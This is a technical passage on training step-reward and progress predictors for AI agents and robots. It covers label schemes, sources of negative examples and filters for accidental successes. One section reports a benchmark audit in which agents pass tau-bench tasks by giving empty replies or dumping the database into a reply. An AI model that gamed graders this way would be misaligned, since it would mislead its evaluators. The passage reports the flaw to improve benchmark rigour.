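| take potato 1 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| go to microwave 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| heat potato 1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| go to diningtable 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| move potato 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The strong agent's chance of finishing barely changes, while the weak agent's stays low until the potato is hot. If the reward is the change in the label, the last action, putting the potato on the table, gives the strong agent 0.01 and the weak agent 0.50, half of the total. Under linear interpolation, both get 0.17. Discounting can produce the same pattern. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that never fails gets exactly the labels in the $q$ = 0.9 column.

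Distance covered and the chance of finishing can also move in opposite directions. Choudhury's ALFWorld agents may take at most 30 actions. If an agent searches for so long that it picks up the potato with its 27th action, its distance covered rises to 0.33, but its chance of finishing is 0 because it needs four more actions and has three left.

The better label depends on its use. An operator deciding whether to abandon a run needs to know the chance of finishing. Distance covered is more useful for reporting how much of a task remains or comparing the work of two different agents, because it does not change with the agent.

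### Promise and progress together

Xi and colleagues argue that a predictor trained only on values ignores how one step leads to the next. Their predictor $M$ learns from two penalties:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

They call the first term promise and the second progress, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the value labels for two consecutive steps are 0.4 and 0.6. One predictor outputs 0.5 and 0.7, while another outputs 0.5 and 0.5. Each is off by 0.1 at both steps, so their promise penalties are the same. The first predictor's outputs rise by 0.2, as the labels do, so its progress penalty is zero. The second predictor's outputs don't rise, so its progress penalty is $0.04\beta$.

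"Progress" here means a change in the chance of success, so neither term measures distance covered. Xi and colleagues use the login page to argue for the second term, because going there takes the agent away from its target. The argument is not entirely convincing, because the agent must log in to post the comment, so a correct estimate of its chance of success would not drop when it reaches the login page. The example is evidence against labels based on resemblance to the goal and against poorly estimated values.

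Xi and colleagues also change the labels. A common version of Monte Carlo labelling sets a step's label to 1 if any restart from there succeeds, so one lucky success in eight counts the same as eight out of eight. They instead use temporal-difference estimation, which needs only one attempt. The last step's label is the actual outcome. Earlier labels combine that outcome with the predictor's own estimates at later steps, and a parameter sets how far ahead to look. This takes far less computation, but if the predictor starts out wrong, some of its errors will carry over into its own labels.

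The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent in WebShop, BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) and TextCraft (a text game about crafting items). The predictors guided a search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight continuations of each.

| Predictor learns | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
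| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The advantage over promise alone is 21.5 points in WebShop and 12.4 in TextCraft, but less than one point in BabyAI. With a smaller agent and a narrower search, promise alone was slightly better in BabyAI, 84.6 to 82.9.

### Step scores without step labels

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* proposes to skip labelling altogether. Many developers publish both a language model that has gone through reinforcement learning and the reference model it started from. The paper scores an action by how much more likely the trained model is to take it:

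$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that kept them close during training. If the trained model heats the potato with probability 0.6 and the reference with probability 0.2, the score is $\beta \log 3$, or $1.10\beta$. If the probabilities for walking to the toaster are 0.05 and 0.2, the score is $-1.39\beta$.

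The paper proves that this ratio equals an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the average action in the same state, even when the environment responds unpredictably. The proof assumes that the trained model is optimal for its training objective, which real models only approximate. The advantage also doesn't measure how far along the task is. If both models would pick up the potato 95% of the time, picking it up scores 0, even though the task depends on it.

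The formula scores single tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, so scoring a step requires combining its token scores. The paper tries several ways, including sums, averages and extremes, and picks the best one for each task. This probably makes its results look better than a user would get on a new task, without knowing in advance which way to use. The choice of reference model also matters. If it is too different from the trained model, the ratio mostly reflects general differences in style, and if it is too similar, there is hardly any signal.

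The paper reports better results than dedicated reward models across five benchmarks. Xia and colleagues found the reverse with a related technique. Their outcome-trained predictor, which derives its step scores from the same kind of ratio, scored 54.7, while tree-search values scored 61.5. However, they trained the predictor specifically on a few agent tasks, so the comparison does not settle whether general post-training gives a better signal.

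### Labels that can fall

None of these methods directly labels the moment when a robot drops a cup as a loss of distance covered. Wang and colleagues do this with two kinds of human annotation: the stages of the task and the frames in which something goes wrong. Each stage has a fixed share of the total progress, based on how long it usually takes. Within a stage, the label rises evenly until an error begins. It then falls by $\beta$ per frame, and after the error it rises by $\alpha^+$ per frame:

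$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right), \qquad \alpha^+ = \frac{B - (v - \beta L)}{n}$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the label was rising, $v$ is its value when the error began, and $L$ is the length of the error in frames. $B$ is the value the label should reach by the end of the stage, and $n$ is the number of frames left until then.

For example, suppose a stage of 100 frames should raise the label from 0.20 to 0.60, or 0.004 per frame. After 50 frames, the label is 0.40. The robot then drops a bottle, and over the 20 frames the error lasts, the label falls by 0.08 to 0.32. Linear interpolation would have raised it to 0.48. Over the remaining 30 frames, the label rises to 0.60, or about 0.009 per frame.

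The size of the drop in the label is a convention. It depends on how long the error lasts and how quickly the label was rising before, so a small slip with a slow recovery can lower the label more than a serious but brief error. The errors also include empty grasps, in which the gripper closes on nothing. Nie and colleagues would not count these as a loss of progress, because an empty grasp doesn't undo anything the robot had achieved.

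Wang and colleagues used the labels to train REMORA, a predictor with a visual memory. After a drop, the camera may show nearly the same scene as before the first grasp, so REMORA assigns probabilities to 201 possible progress values and takes the peak nearest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, replacing this rule with the median of the probabilities raised the mean error from 0.033 to 0.060. An earlier predictor, SARM, had an error of 0.035 on the same task and ordered the frames slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 compared with REMORA's 0.959. Both predictors were trained on the same falling labels, so their scores do not show whether such labels are better than linear ones.

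Nie and colleagues avoid choosing a number for the loss. For clean successful runs, their method, Event2Reward, keeps linear interpolation. For runs with errors, annotators mark only which moments should score lower than others, or about the same. They distinguish four kinds of event:

| Event | What the predictor should learn |
|---|---|
| Stall | Score stays near its earlier level |
| Regression and recovery | Score is lower during the setback than before or after |
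| No further progress, in a failed run | Score does not rise above its earlier level |
| Regression without recovery, in a failed run | Score falls and stays lower |

For a dropped cup that the robot picks up again, the penalty at each moment of the setback is

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{after}}) + m\big)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted progress and $m$ is a required margin. If the predictions are 0.60 before the drop, 0.65 after the recovery and 0.58 in between, a margin of 0.05 gives a penalty of $0.03^2$, or 0.0009. At 0.55 or below there is no penalty. The same idea would suit the BlocksWorld example in which a random action lifts the red block off a finished tower: an annotator could mark the new state as worse than the finished one without having to defend 0.88 or 0.

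Labels can differ even for these simpler judgements. A language model and human annotators independently classified 8,146 runs. They agreed on the main category for 88% of them, and reviewers settled the rest.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Nie and colleagues tested what the labels contribute. They trained predictors on different combinations of labels, then used each predictor to reward a simulated robot as it learned four tasks. The middle column gives the robot's average success over the course of training. The last column gives the average range of predictions within a run, where they report it.

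| Labels | Average success during training | Range of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 19.6% | 0.59 |
| Time, plus preferences between whole runs | 19.4% | – |
| Time, plus relations within runs | 36.7% | 0.51 |

Adding relations nearly doubled average success, while preferences between whole runs made no difference. A control that used the same mixture of runs without the penalty for relations reached only 19.1%, so the extra data alone does not explain the gain. The time labels are still necessary. A predictor that continued training on relations alone satisfied more of them (59%, against 54% with both) and learned roughly the right order, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 within a run, which is too little to provide a useful reward.

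On real robots, the approach reached 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, after 30 minutes of training. The best competing predictor, Robometer, which learns from time labels and preferences between whole runs, reached 37.8%. On three easier manipulation tasks, the approach reached 90.0% and Robometer 81.7%. For each task, a person spent about a minute marking the events in five imperfect runs.

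## Where negative examples come from

Imperfect runs can teach a predictor a lot, but someone has to collect them and often mark what went wrong. Random runs need no expert or annotator, and Shen and colleagues use them for all the negative examples in RewardPrediction.

The random policy chooses from every action the environment accepts, so a random run could in principle do anything a capable agent could.

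Each random run has the same task as one of the demonstrations, so a predictor has to use the actions and observations to tell them apart. If the positive examples were all about potatoes and the negatives all about lamps, it could sort them by the goal alone. Even with matched tasks, random runs can be easy to recognise because they look aimless. In the random run for the potato task, the agent goes to a closed cabinet and leaves without opening it, and a predictor can detect that kind of behaviour without using the goal.

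### Zero at every step

Shen and colleagues label every step of a random run 0 because random actions rarely advance a task, but sometimes they do. Suppose the agent in a random run goes to countertop 3 and takes the potato. The same two actions raise the label to 0.33 in the demonstration, but the label stays at 0 in the random run. The agent is holding the same potato in both cases, so at least one label must be wrong.

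The damage depends on the training objective. With squared error, a predictor learns a weighted average of the two labels, which is 0.17 if both records are equally common. With the ranking loss, which Shen and colleagues use, two identical records always get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If the random run visited a drawer first, the loss trains the model to treat that visit as a reason for the lower score. Some pairs are in the wrong order. The demonstration has a label of 0.17 after its first action, so the labels rank an agent that is looking at the potato above one that is already holding it.

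This should be rare in ALFWorld. Assuming about 30 actions are available at each step, a random run of seven actions has six chances to make these two moves in a row, each with a probability of 1/900. About one run in 150 would do so, or about 230 in 35,000.

In BlocksWorld it is much more likely. Suppose three blocks are on the table and the goal is to stack red on blue and blue on orange. The random policy chooses from three legal moves, then from another three once it is holding a block. It therefore has a 1 in 9 chance of starting with the two correct moves, which are half of the solution.

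Shen and colleagues discard any random run that matches part of a demonstration, mainly to keep successes out of the negatives. How much this also reduces the conflict depends on how long a match must be. If one shared action is enough, the filter discards the random run with the potato, but also almost every other negative example that contains a useful action. If the match must be longer, a run that picks up the potato after handling the bread can stay in the data with its zero labels.

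The flat label also makes the correlation used to compute EPIC distance undefined, so the benchmark needs a special rule to score a random run on its own.

### What a classifier learns from expert and random runs

Suppose a model has to decide whether a run came from the expert or the random policy, and it sees equal numbers of each. Let $p_{\text{expert}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{random}}(x)$ be the probabilities that each source produces the run $x$, and let $D$ be the model's estimate that the expert produced it. With cross-entropy, the run contributes this much to the expected loss, up to a constant factor:

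$$-p_{\text{expert}}(x)\log D - p_{\text{random}}(x)\log(1-D)$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $D$ is zero, so $p_{\text{expert}}/D = p_{\text{random}}/(1-D)$. Solving for $D$ gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(x) + p_{\text{random}}(x)}$$

If the expert produces a run nine times as often as the random policy, the best estimate is 0.9, whether or not the run succeeds.

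The ranking loss leads to the same quantity when each pair sets an expert run against a random one. Given runs $x$ and $y$, one from each source, the probability that $x$ is the expert's is

$$\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)\,p_{\text{random}}(y)}{p_{\text{expert}}(x)\,p_{\text{random}}(y) + p_{\text{random}}(x)\,p_{\text{expert}}(y)}$$

The ranking loss reproduces this probability when each run's score is $\log(p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{random}})$ plus any constant. The predictor therefore learns how much more a run resembles the expert's behaviour than random behaviour. It would also learn the order of the steps from pairs drawn from the same demonstration, but those pairs contain no failures.

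As an example of a near miss, suppose the agent heats the potato correctly and then puts it on a side table instead of the dining table. Assume again that 30 actions are available at every step. The expert takes the best action 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 29. It is then 27 times as likely as the random policy to take the best action, and 0.103 times as likely to take any given other action. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for its steps.

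| Run | Outcome | Expert-to-random ratio | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six best actions | Success | 387 million | 1.0000 |
| Four best actions, then the hot potato goes on the side table | Failure | 5,700 | 0.9998 |
| Ten empty cabinets, then the six best actions | Success | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| Seven aimless actions | Failure | 0.0000001 | 0.0000 |

The near miss gets almost the highest possible score, while a successful run that began with a search gets 0.05. The classifier is doing what it was trained to do, since the near miss looks much more like the expert than like a random walk.

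The classifier can separate success from failure only if every successful run is more likely to come from the expert than from the random policy, and every failed run is more likely to come from the random policy. The first condition fails with a solver that already knows where everything is, because it never searches, and the second fails with near misses.

A trained network only approximates this optimum, and its scores for runs that neither source produces depend on how it generalises. It might learn from thousands of tasks that the object should end up in the place named in the goal. But the random data doesn't force it to learn this, because a random run almost never gets as far as holding a heated potato. Random negatives therefore work best for judging weak agents, which mostly fail by wandering about, whereas a competent agent's failures are more likely to be near misses.

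### Rewound demonstrations

Robotics researchers also use randomised policies to produce failures, but other easy methods start from a successful run. Zhang and colleagues list several in their survey: cutting the run short, reversing it, pairing it with the wrong instruction, or adding noise to the actions.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, used reversal to train a reward model for robot arms from a small set of demonstrations. The model learns to predict progress directly, and rewound videos stand in for failed attempts. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use the same idea and give a recipe for it. They pick three moments in a successful video and build a forward clip and a rewound one. For a ten-frame video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf, with frames 1, 4 and 8 as the three moments, the clips would look like this:

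| Clip | Frames | Progress targets |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 to 8 | Rise from 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Partly rewound | 1 to 8, then back to 4 | Rise to 0.8, then fall to 0.4 |
| Fully rewound | 8 back to 1 | Fall from 0.8 to 0.1 |

Rewinding produces labels that fall when progress is lost, without anyone annotating errors. It also prevents a predictor from scoring well by counting frames, because a longer clip can have a lower final label than a shorter one.

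However, a rewound video is not always a believable failure. Rewinding shows the robot carrying a cup smoothly back to the table, whereas in a real failure the cup would drop from the gripper. A rewound video of pouring shows water rising into the jug, so a predictor could learn to recognise impossible motion instead of lost progress. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that unrealistic failures can introduce such artefacts. The problem is worse in text. In a reversed potato record, the potato would cool down in the microwave, and ALFWorld would never print the replies in that order.

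*ReWiND* reports scores up to 2.4 times those of competing methods on measures of how well the rewards generalise and match the quality of a policy. It also reports adapting to new tasks twice as well as the baselines in simulation and improving the performance of real two-armed robots fivefold. These figures are for the whole method, including policy pre-training, so they do not show how much of the gain came from rewinding.

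### The learner's own attempts

Another source of negatives is the agent in training. InversePRM, which Choudhury developed for cases where the environment reports no outcome, takes this approach. The idea comes from adversarial imitation, in which a reward function and an agent play against each other:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)]$$

The reward function $r$ tries to score the expert's actions above the agent's, and the agent's policy $\pi$ tries to close the gap. InversePRM does this in rounds:

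1. It labels every step of the expert demonstrations 1.
2. The agent attempts the tasks. All its steps get the label 0 and join the negatives from earlier rounds.
3. A predictor $Q$ learns to tell the two sets apart.
4. The agent trains to raise its predicted score without moving too far from its previous behaviour. Then the next round begins.

The classifier does not use $Q$ on its own. It uses the difference between the score now and the discounted score at the next step:

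$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log \sigma(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a'))\big)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the current agent would take there. Since $Q$ is all the reward still to come, the difference is the reward for the present step. (Choudhury prints a plus sign before the second term, which is presumably a misprint because it would reward wrong answers.)

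This makes $Q$ useful for choosing between actions but unsuitable as a progress estimate. If every correct step earns 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, $Q$ falls as the agent gets closer to finishing the potato task, from 6 at the first step, when six correct steps remain, to 1 at the last.

The learning agent's attempts make harder negatives because they include its actual mistakes. In the formula for the optimal classifier, the agent's probability replaces that of the random policy. Suppose the agent puts the hot potato on the side table exactly as described above in one attempt out of 20. With the same expert as before, the classifier's estimate for that near miss falls from 0.9998 to 0.0002. The estimate for the successful search does not improve, because the agent searches and the expert doesn't. The agent's successful attempts are also labelled zero, and the starting agent in the experiments already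 solved 65% of its test tasks.

As the agent improves, the classifier has more difficulty distinguishing its runs from the expert's. If the agent behaved exactly like the expert, the best estimate would be 0.5 for every run. That is the goal in adversarial imitation, but a predictor that always returns 0.5 is useless for judging progress.

Choudhury tested InversePRM in ALFWorld with 10,000 expert demonstrations. The expert was a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the learner had 3 billion.

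| Agent | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Expert | 91.0% |
| Trained to imitate the demonstrations | 63.4% |
| InversePRM, before training | 64.9% |
| InversePRM, after one round | 82.8% |
| InversePRM, after two rounds | 86.6% |

Imitation alone does much worse with the same demonstrations, probably because an imitator has rarely seen how to recover from its own mistakes. Choudhury's outcome-based method was about nine points behind InversePRM after one round but less than one point after two. The saving in attempts is hard to judge because the paper gives the outcome-based method's attempts per round as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another.

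The predictor improves the success rate much less for an agent that has not trained with it. When the predictor chose among up to 32 responses from the starting agent at each step, the success rate rose only from 64.9% to 69.0%.

### Attempts ranked by outcome

If the environment reports outcomes, there is no need to treat all the agent's attempts as failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, pair the agent's better attempts at a task with its worse ones. They let the agent try each task eight times and score the results with a rule or a judge. The predictor is a language model $\pi_\phi$ that learns from each pair of a better attempt $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$:

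$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)$$

This is the usual ranking loss, with a log-ratio as the score. The reference $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the agent that made the attempts. The same ratio for a single action gives the score for that step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores actions in a similar way but uses models that are already trained, whereas Liu and colleagues update their predictor together with the agent.

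Liu and colleagues train the agent on both the outcome and the step scores. They standardise each by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then add the results. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the outcome part is 1.73 for every step of a successful attempt and −0.58 for every step of a failed one. A good search step in a failed attempt, scoring one standard deviation above the mean, therefore totals 0.42. The agent still learns to repeat that step, which it could not do if every step of the failed attempt received zero.

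The experiments cover three environments. In WebShop and VisualSokoban, an attempt counts as positive if its success score is above zero. VisualSokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where some mistakes are irreversible. SOTOPIA is a set of role-played conversations in which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the agent reached its goal, and an attempt counts as positive if it scores above 6. The table compares the method with RLOO using outcomes alone. RLOO is the reinforcement learning algorithm the method builds on.

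| Training | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Outcomes only (RLOO) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| Outcomes and step scores | 86.5% | 91.7% |

In a separate comparison with one training run per variant, adding step scores to the outcome before standardising gave 81.3% in WebShop, while standardising each separately gave 89.1%. In VisualSokoban, using the environment's own step penalties instead of learned scores lowered the result from 93.0% to 87.5%.

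The gains in SOTOPIA are smaller than Liu and colleagues suggest. They claim an improvement of up to 48% in hard conversations with GPT-4o as the partner, but the average rose from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, a gain of 0.48 points or about 7%.

Unlike random runs, outcome-ranked pairs require attempts at the same task to have different outcomes, so a task yields no pair if all eight attempts fail. The hardest tasks therefore contribute least at the start of training, when the agent most needs help with them.

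### Recorded robot failures

Robots fail often, and laboratories have many recordings of failed attempts that nobody has labelled step by step. Linear labels would be wrong for failures, so Liang and colleagues use these recordings without progress labels.

The RBM-1M dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Most sources are existing collections of demonstrations, simulated runs and failed attempts. Expert runs get linear progress labels, and runs with a partial score keep that score as their label. Failed runs without a score have no progress label and are used only in comparisons.

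Robometer, the model that Liang and colleagues trained on this data, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It learns from the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}}$$

The preference loss asks which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. The progress loss applies to each frame of one video, if it has labels, and the success loss asks whether the task is complete at that frame. Both videos have eight frames, sampled evenly, so the model cannot use their length as a clue. There are three kinds of comparison:

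| Preferred video | Rejected video | Progress target for the rejected video |
|---|---|---|
| Expert run | Failed run with the same instruction | None |
| Run that matches the instruction | Run made for another instruction | 0 throughout |
| Forward clip | Rewound clip | Falls as the video runs backwards |

Comparing an expert run with a failed run avoids the conflict in the potato example. The model learns that the failed run is worse overall, without being taught that its good steps were worth nothing. The conflict returns when a video is paired with the instruction for a different task. If the instruction is to pick up the cup, a video of a robot putting the cup on a shelf would get zeros throughout, even though the robot does pick it up.

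To test what the comparisons contribute, Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without them. They trained one set of versions on 1,709 successful runs in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and added 1,929 failed runs for the version with failures. They trained another set on RBM-1M and tested it on new recordings of real robots and human hands from three institutions. The order score below is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the final predictions rank failed, partly successful and successful runs. The last column gives the correlation between predictions and time on successful runs.

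| Training | Order, LIBERO | Order, new recordings | Correlation, new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons, no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement on the new recordings came before any real failures were added to the training data, so rewound videos and wrong instructions are useful negatives. Adding real failures helped further, especially in LIBERO. The correlation on successful runs hardly changed, so a test that used only successful runs would not have shown the improvement.

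Liang and colleagues also retrained the *ReWiND* model on RBM-1M, and its order score on the new recordings was only 0.01. This is weak evidence against rewinding, because a 500-million-parameter version of the *ReWiND* network also scored 0.01 when they trained it with Robometer's objectives. The more likely cause of the low scores is the network, which lacks Robometer's large pre-trained model.

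The better order scores seem to carry over to robot learning. On two LIBERO tasks that the predictor had not seen, a simulated robot learned two to four times as efficiently with rewards from the version trained with failures as with a success signal alone. It also learned faster than with rewards from the other versions. Nie and colleagues found no benefit from adding preferences between whole runs to time labels. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and training data. A preference between whole runs also cannot show when an attempt went wrong.

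When a real robot had to put a bowl on a table, training with Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward, an earlier model, raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Its training data also included negatives made by pairing successful videos with altered instructions, so negatives of this kind do not reliably prevent the mistake.

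### Small edits to good runs

Near misses can also be made on purpose. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of trajectories from agents that use software tools. It is a test set, so it comes with no training objective of its own. Its negatives are meant to be hard to reject by length or formatting, and they come from three sources:

- **Natural failures.** Several language models attempt the tasks and make their own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool or following an outdated plan.
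- **Rule-based changes.** A program introduces a known error. It may drop a requirement, swap one entity for another, get a budget wrong, or make the agent repeat a failed call without changing anything.
- **Minimal edits.** The builders start from a high-scoring run and change a little of the text that the agent writes. The recorded tool calls and their results stay the same.

Minimal edits to a successful trajectory create negative examples that each isolate one fault. Suppose an agent searches for flights and finds one that meets every requirement. In the edited version, the search and its results are identical, but the agent recommends a slightly worse flight. A judge has to compare the recommendation with the results to notice the fault.

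Whether these edits should lower a run's progress label depends on the task. If the task is to recommend a flight, the edited run has failed at the last step. If the task is to book one and the recorded calls already include the correct booking, both versions end with the same booking. The edited run is worse written but just as complete, so a lower progress label would be false. By contrast, Chen and colleagues made their negatives by choosing the wrong size of jeans, which changed the action and made the purchase itself wrong.

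Rule-based changes have a different weakness. If a program changes the agent's action but leaves the environment's old reply in place, the record contradicts itself, and a predictor can learn to spot the contradiction. Running the changed actions in the environment avoids this.

### Cost, realism and difficulty

No source of negatives is best in every respect. The ratings below are rough and assume that successful runs are already available.

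| Source | Cost | Realism | Difficulty for the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Very low | Real replies, aimless behaviour | Low |
| Rewound success | Very low | Real frames, sometimes impossible motion | Medium |
| Wrong instruction | Very low | Real run, artificial pairing | Higher when the instructions are similar |
| Learner's own attempts | Medium, with new attempts every round | High | Rises as the agent improves |
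| Attempts ranked by outcome | Medium, plus a check of each outcome | High | Rises as the agent improves |
| Recorded robot failures | High to collect, low to reuse | High | Varies with the recording |
| Small edits | Low to medium, with checks on each edit | High if the record stays consistent | High |

In text environments, replaying an edited demonstration could produce realistic near misses with little more effort than random runs take. A program would take the solver's actions for the potato task, replace the dining table with a side table, and run the new sequence in the simulator. The replies would come from the simulator itself, which would also confirm that the attempt had failed.

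The near miss could then be used in two pairs, as the rejected run against the full demonstration and as the preferred run against a random walk. These pairs are enough for the ranking loss, but regression would also require someone to choose a target value for the final step. At least two values are reasonable: 0.67, because four of the six actions were right, and 0.33, because one of ALFWorld's three goal-conditions is met.

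## Accidental successes among the negatives

An accidental success is a trajectory that was labelled negative even though it completed the task. A run that leaves the hot potato on the wrong table, by contrast, is a real failure. Training on accidental successes teaches a predictor to assign no value to a finished task.

The expected number of these runs is the number of negatives times the chance that one of them succeeds. Shen and colleagues generated 35,000 training pairs per environment, which gives:

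| Chance that a random run succeeds | Expected accidental successes in 35,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 |
| 1 in 36 | 972 |

ALFWorld is probably near or below the top row. With 30 actions available at each step, a random policy makes the six moves of the potato demonstration in a row once in 729 million attempts on average. Longer runs and other routes improve the odds, but from a very low base.

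The bottom row comes from the BlocksWorld problem with three blocks on the table, where the first two moves are right with probability 1/9. The policy then chooses between two legal moves, and between two again once it holds the red block, so it solves the problem in four moves with probability 1/9 × 1/4, or 1/36. If runs last eight moves, 7.4% of them, or about 2,600 in 35,000, reach the goal at some point. Larger problems are much harder to solve by chance.

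### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can succeed by accident without acting. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten widely used benchmarks, including *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change the company's database. The benchmark scores success by comparing the final database with the correct one.

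Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by returning only empty responses. An agent that did this passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the right answer is sometimes "N/A", and the language model that grades replies accepted an empty reply. In τ-bench, an agent that copies the whole database into its reply passes another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because the grader only checks that the reply contains the right text.

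It is debatable whether doing nothing should count as success, since the customer never learns that the ticket can't be changed. But labelling idle runs as negatives in the airline tasks would contradict the environment's scoring 38% of the time. RewardPrediction has less of this problem because a solver or a person completed every task in it by acting.

### What the overlap filter removes

To filter out accidental successes, Shen and colleagues discard any random run that "overlaps with, or matches any sub-segment of, an expert demonstration".

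This filter certainly catches a random run that repeats the whole demonstration, but the paper does not specify how long a match must be. The three-block problem shows how much the length matters. Its demonstration has four actions: pick up blue, stack it on orange, pick up red, stack it on blue. The middle column of the table gives the share of all four-action random runs that the filter would discard. The last column gives the share it would catch among longer runs that first reach the goal on their sixth action.

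| Match needed | Four-action runs discarded | Six-action successes caught |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 85% | 100% |
| Two actions in a row | 32% | 100% |
| The whole demonstration | 3% | 36% |

If one shared action counts as a match, the filter removes every run except those in which the agent moves only the orange block. If the match must cover the whole demonstration, most of the six-action successes stay in the data labelled as failures. In one of them, the agent puts the blue block on the orange one, picks up the red block, puts it down, and then finishes the tower.

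In the potato pair printed in the paper, the positive example ends with a padded step, "go to toaster 1", and the random run ends with the same action. The filter kept this pair, so either one shared action is not enough to exclude a pair or the comparison ignores padding.

Matching two actions works well in the three-block problem only because every solution ends with the same two moves. Solutions vary more in other tasks. In WebShop, for example, an agent could use a different search and product page to buy another product that also fits the request, so its run might share only the click on "Buy" with the demonstration. A one-action filter would remove this success, but it would also discard every random run that buys anything, leaving no wrong purchases among the negatives.

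### Zero, or merely not 1

Even a perfect filter for accidental successes would not justify labelling the remaining negatives 0. Shen and colleagues set these labels to 0 in the main text, but in the appendix, where they explain the filter, they claim only that the labels are not 1. Removing the successes establishes that, but a label of 0.4 would be equally consistent with it.

A failed run should not be labelled 1, but 0 can also be wrong, most clearly where the native reward is graded. For the earlier request for waterproof sneakers, a random run that buys sneakers meeting only the price limit fails the task but gets a native reward of 1/4, so a label of 0 is lower than the environment's own score.

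The weaker claim, that a random run's progress is not 1, is enough for a ranking loss that places a complete demonstration above that run. Ranking the demonstration's first step, labelled 0.17, above the same run is correct only if the run's progress is below 0.17, which the weaker claim does not establish. The claim also gives no target number for regression.

### Checking the success signal

A simpler way to find accidental successes is to check the native reward, since all five environments report success and the random policy has to run in them anyway. A program can discard any run whose reward ever reaches its maximum. It should check every step, because in BlocksWorld the next random action may take the finished tower apart.

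| Random run | Overlap filter | Success check |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task as the demonstration does | Discards it | Discards it |
| Completes it by another route | May keep it | Discards it |
| Takes the potato, then wanders | May discard it | Keeps it |
| Shares nothing with the demonstration and fails | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The success check is also better for partial progress, because it keeps the useful run in the third row in the data. That run still needs a better label than 0, but it can be relabelled. Shen and colleagues already record native rewards to label the padding, so the check would take almost no extra work.

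It inherits the environment's mistakes. In τ-bench, it would remove the idle runs on impossible tasks whether or not the agent deserved to pass. It also can't find real successes that a checker rejects.

### When the agent succeeds often

Some environments provide no success signal for checking the negatives. Accidental successes are also far more common when the negatives come from a trained agent, as in InversePRM, where the learner started with a 65% success rate.

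To see the effect, suppose the data contain equal numbers of expert and agent runs. The expert always succeeds, and a share $q$ of the agent's runs succeed in the same way as the expert's. Any given successful run is then $q$ times as common among the agent's runs as among the expert's, so the optimal classifier for telling the two sources apart scores it

$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{expert}} + q\,p_{\text{expert}}} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

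| Share of agent runs that succeed | Score of a success |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 |
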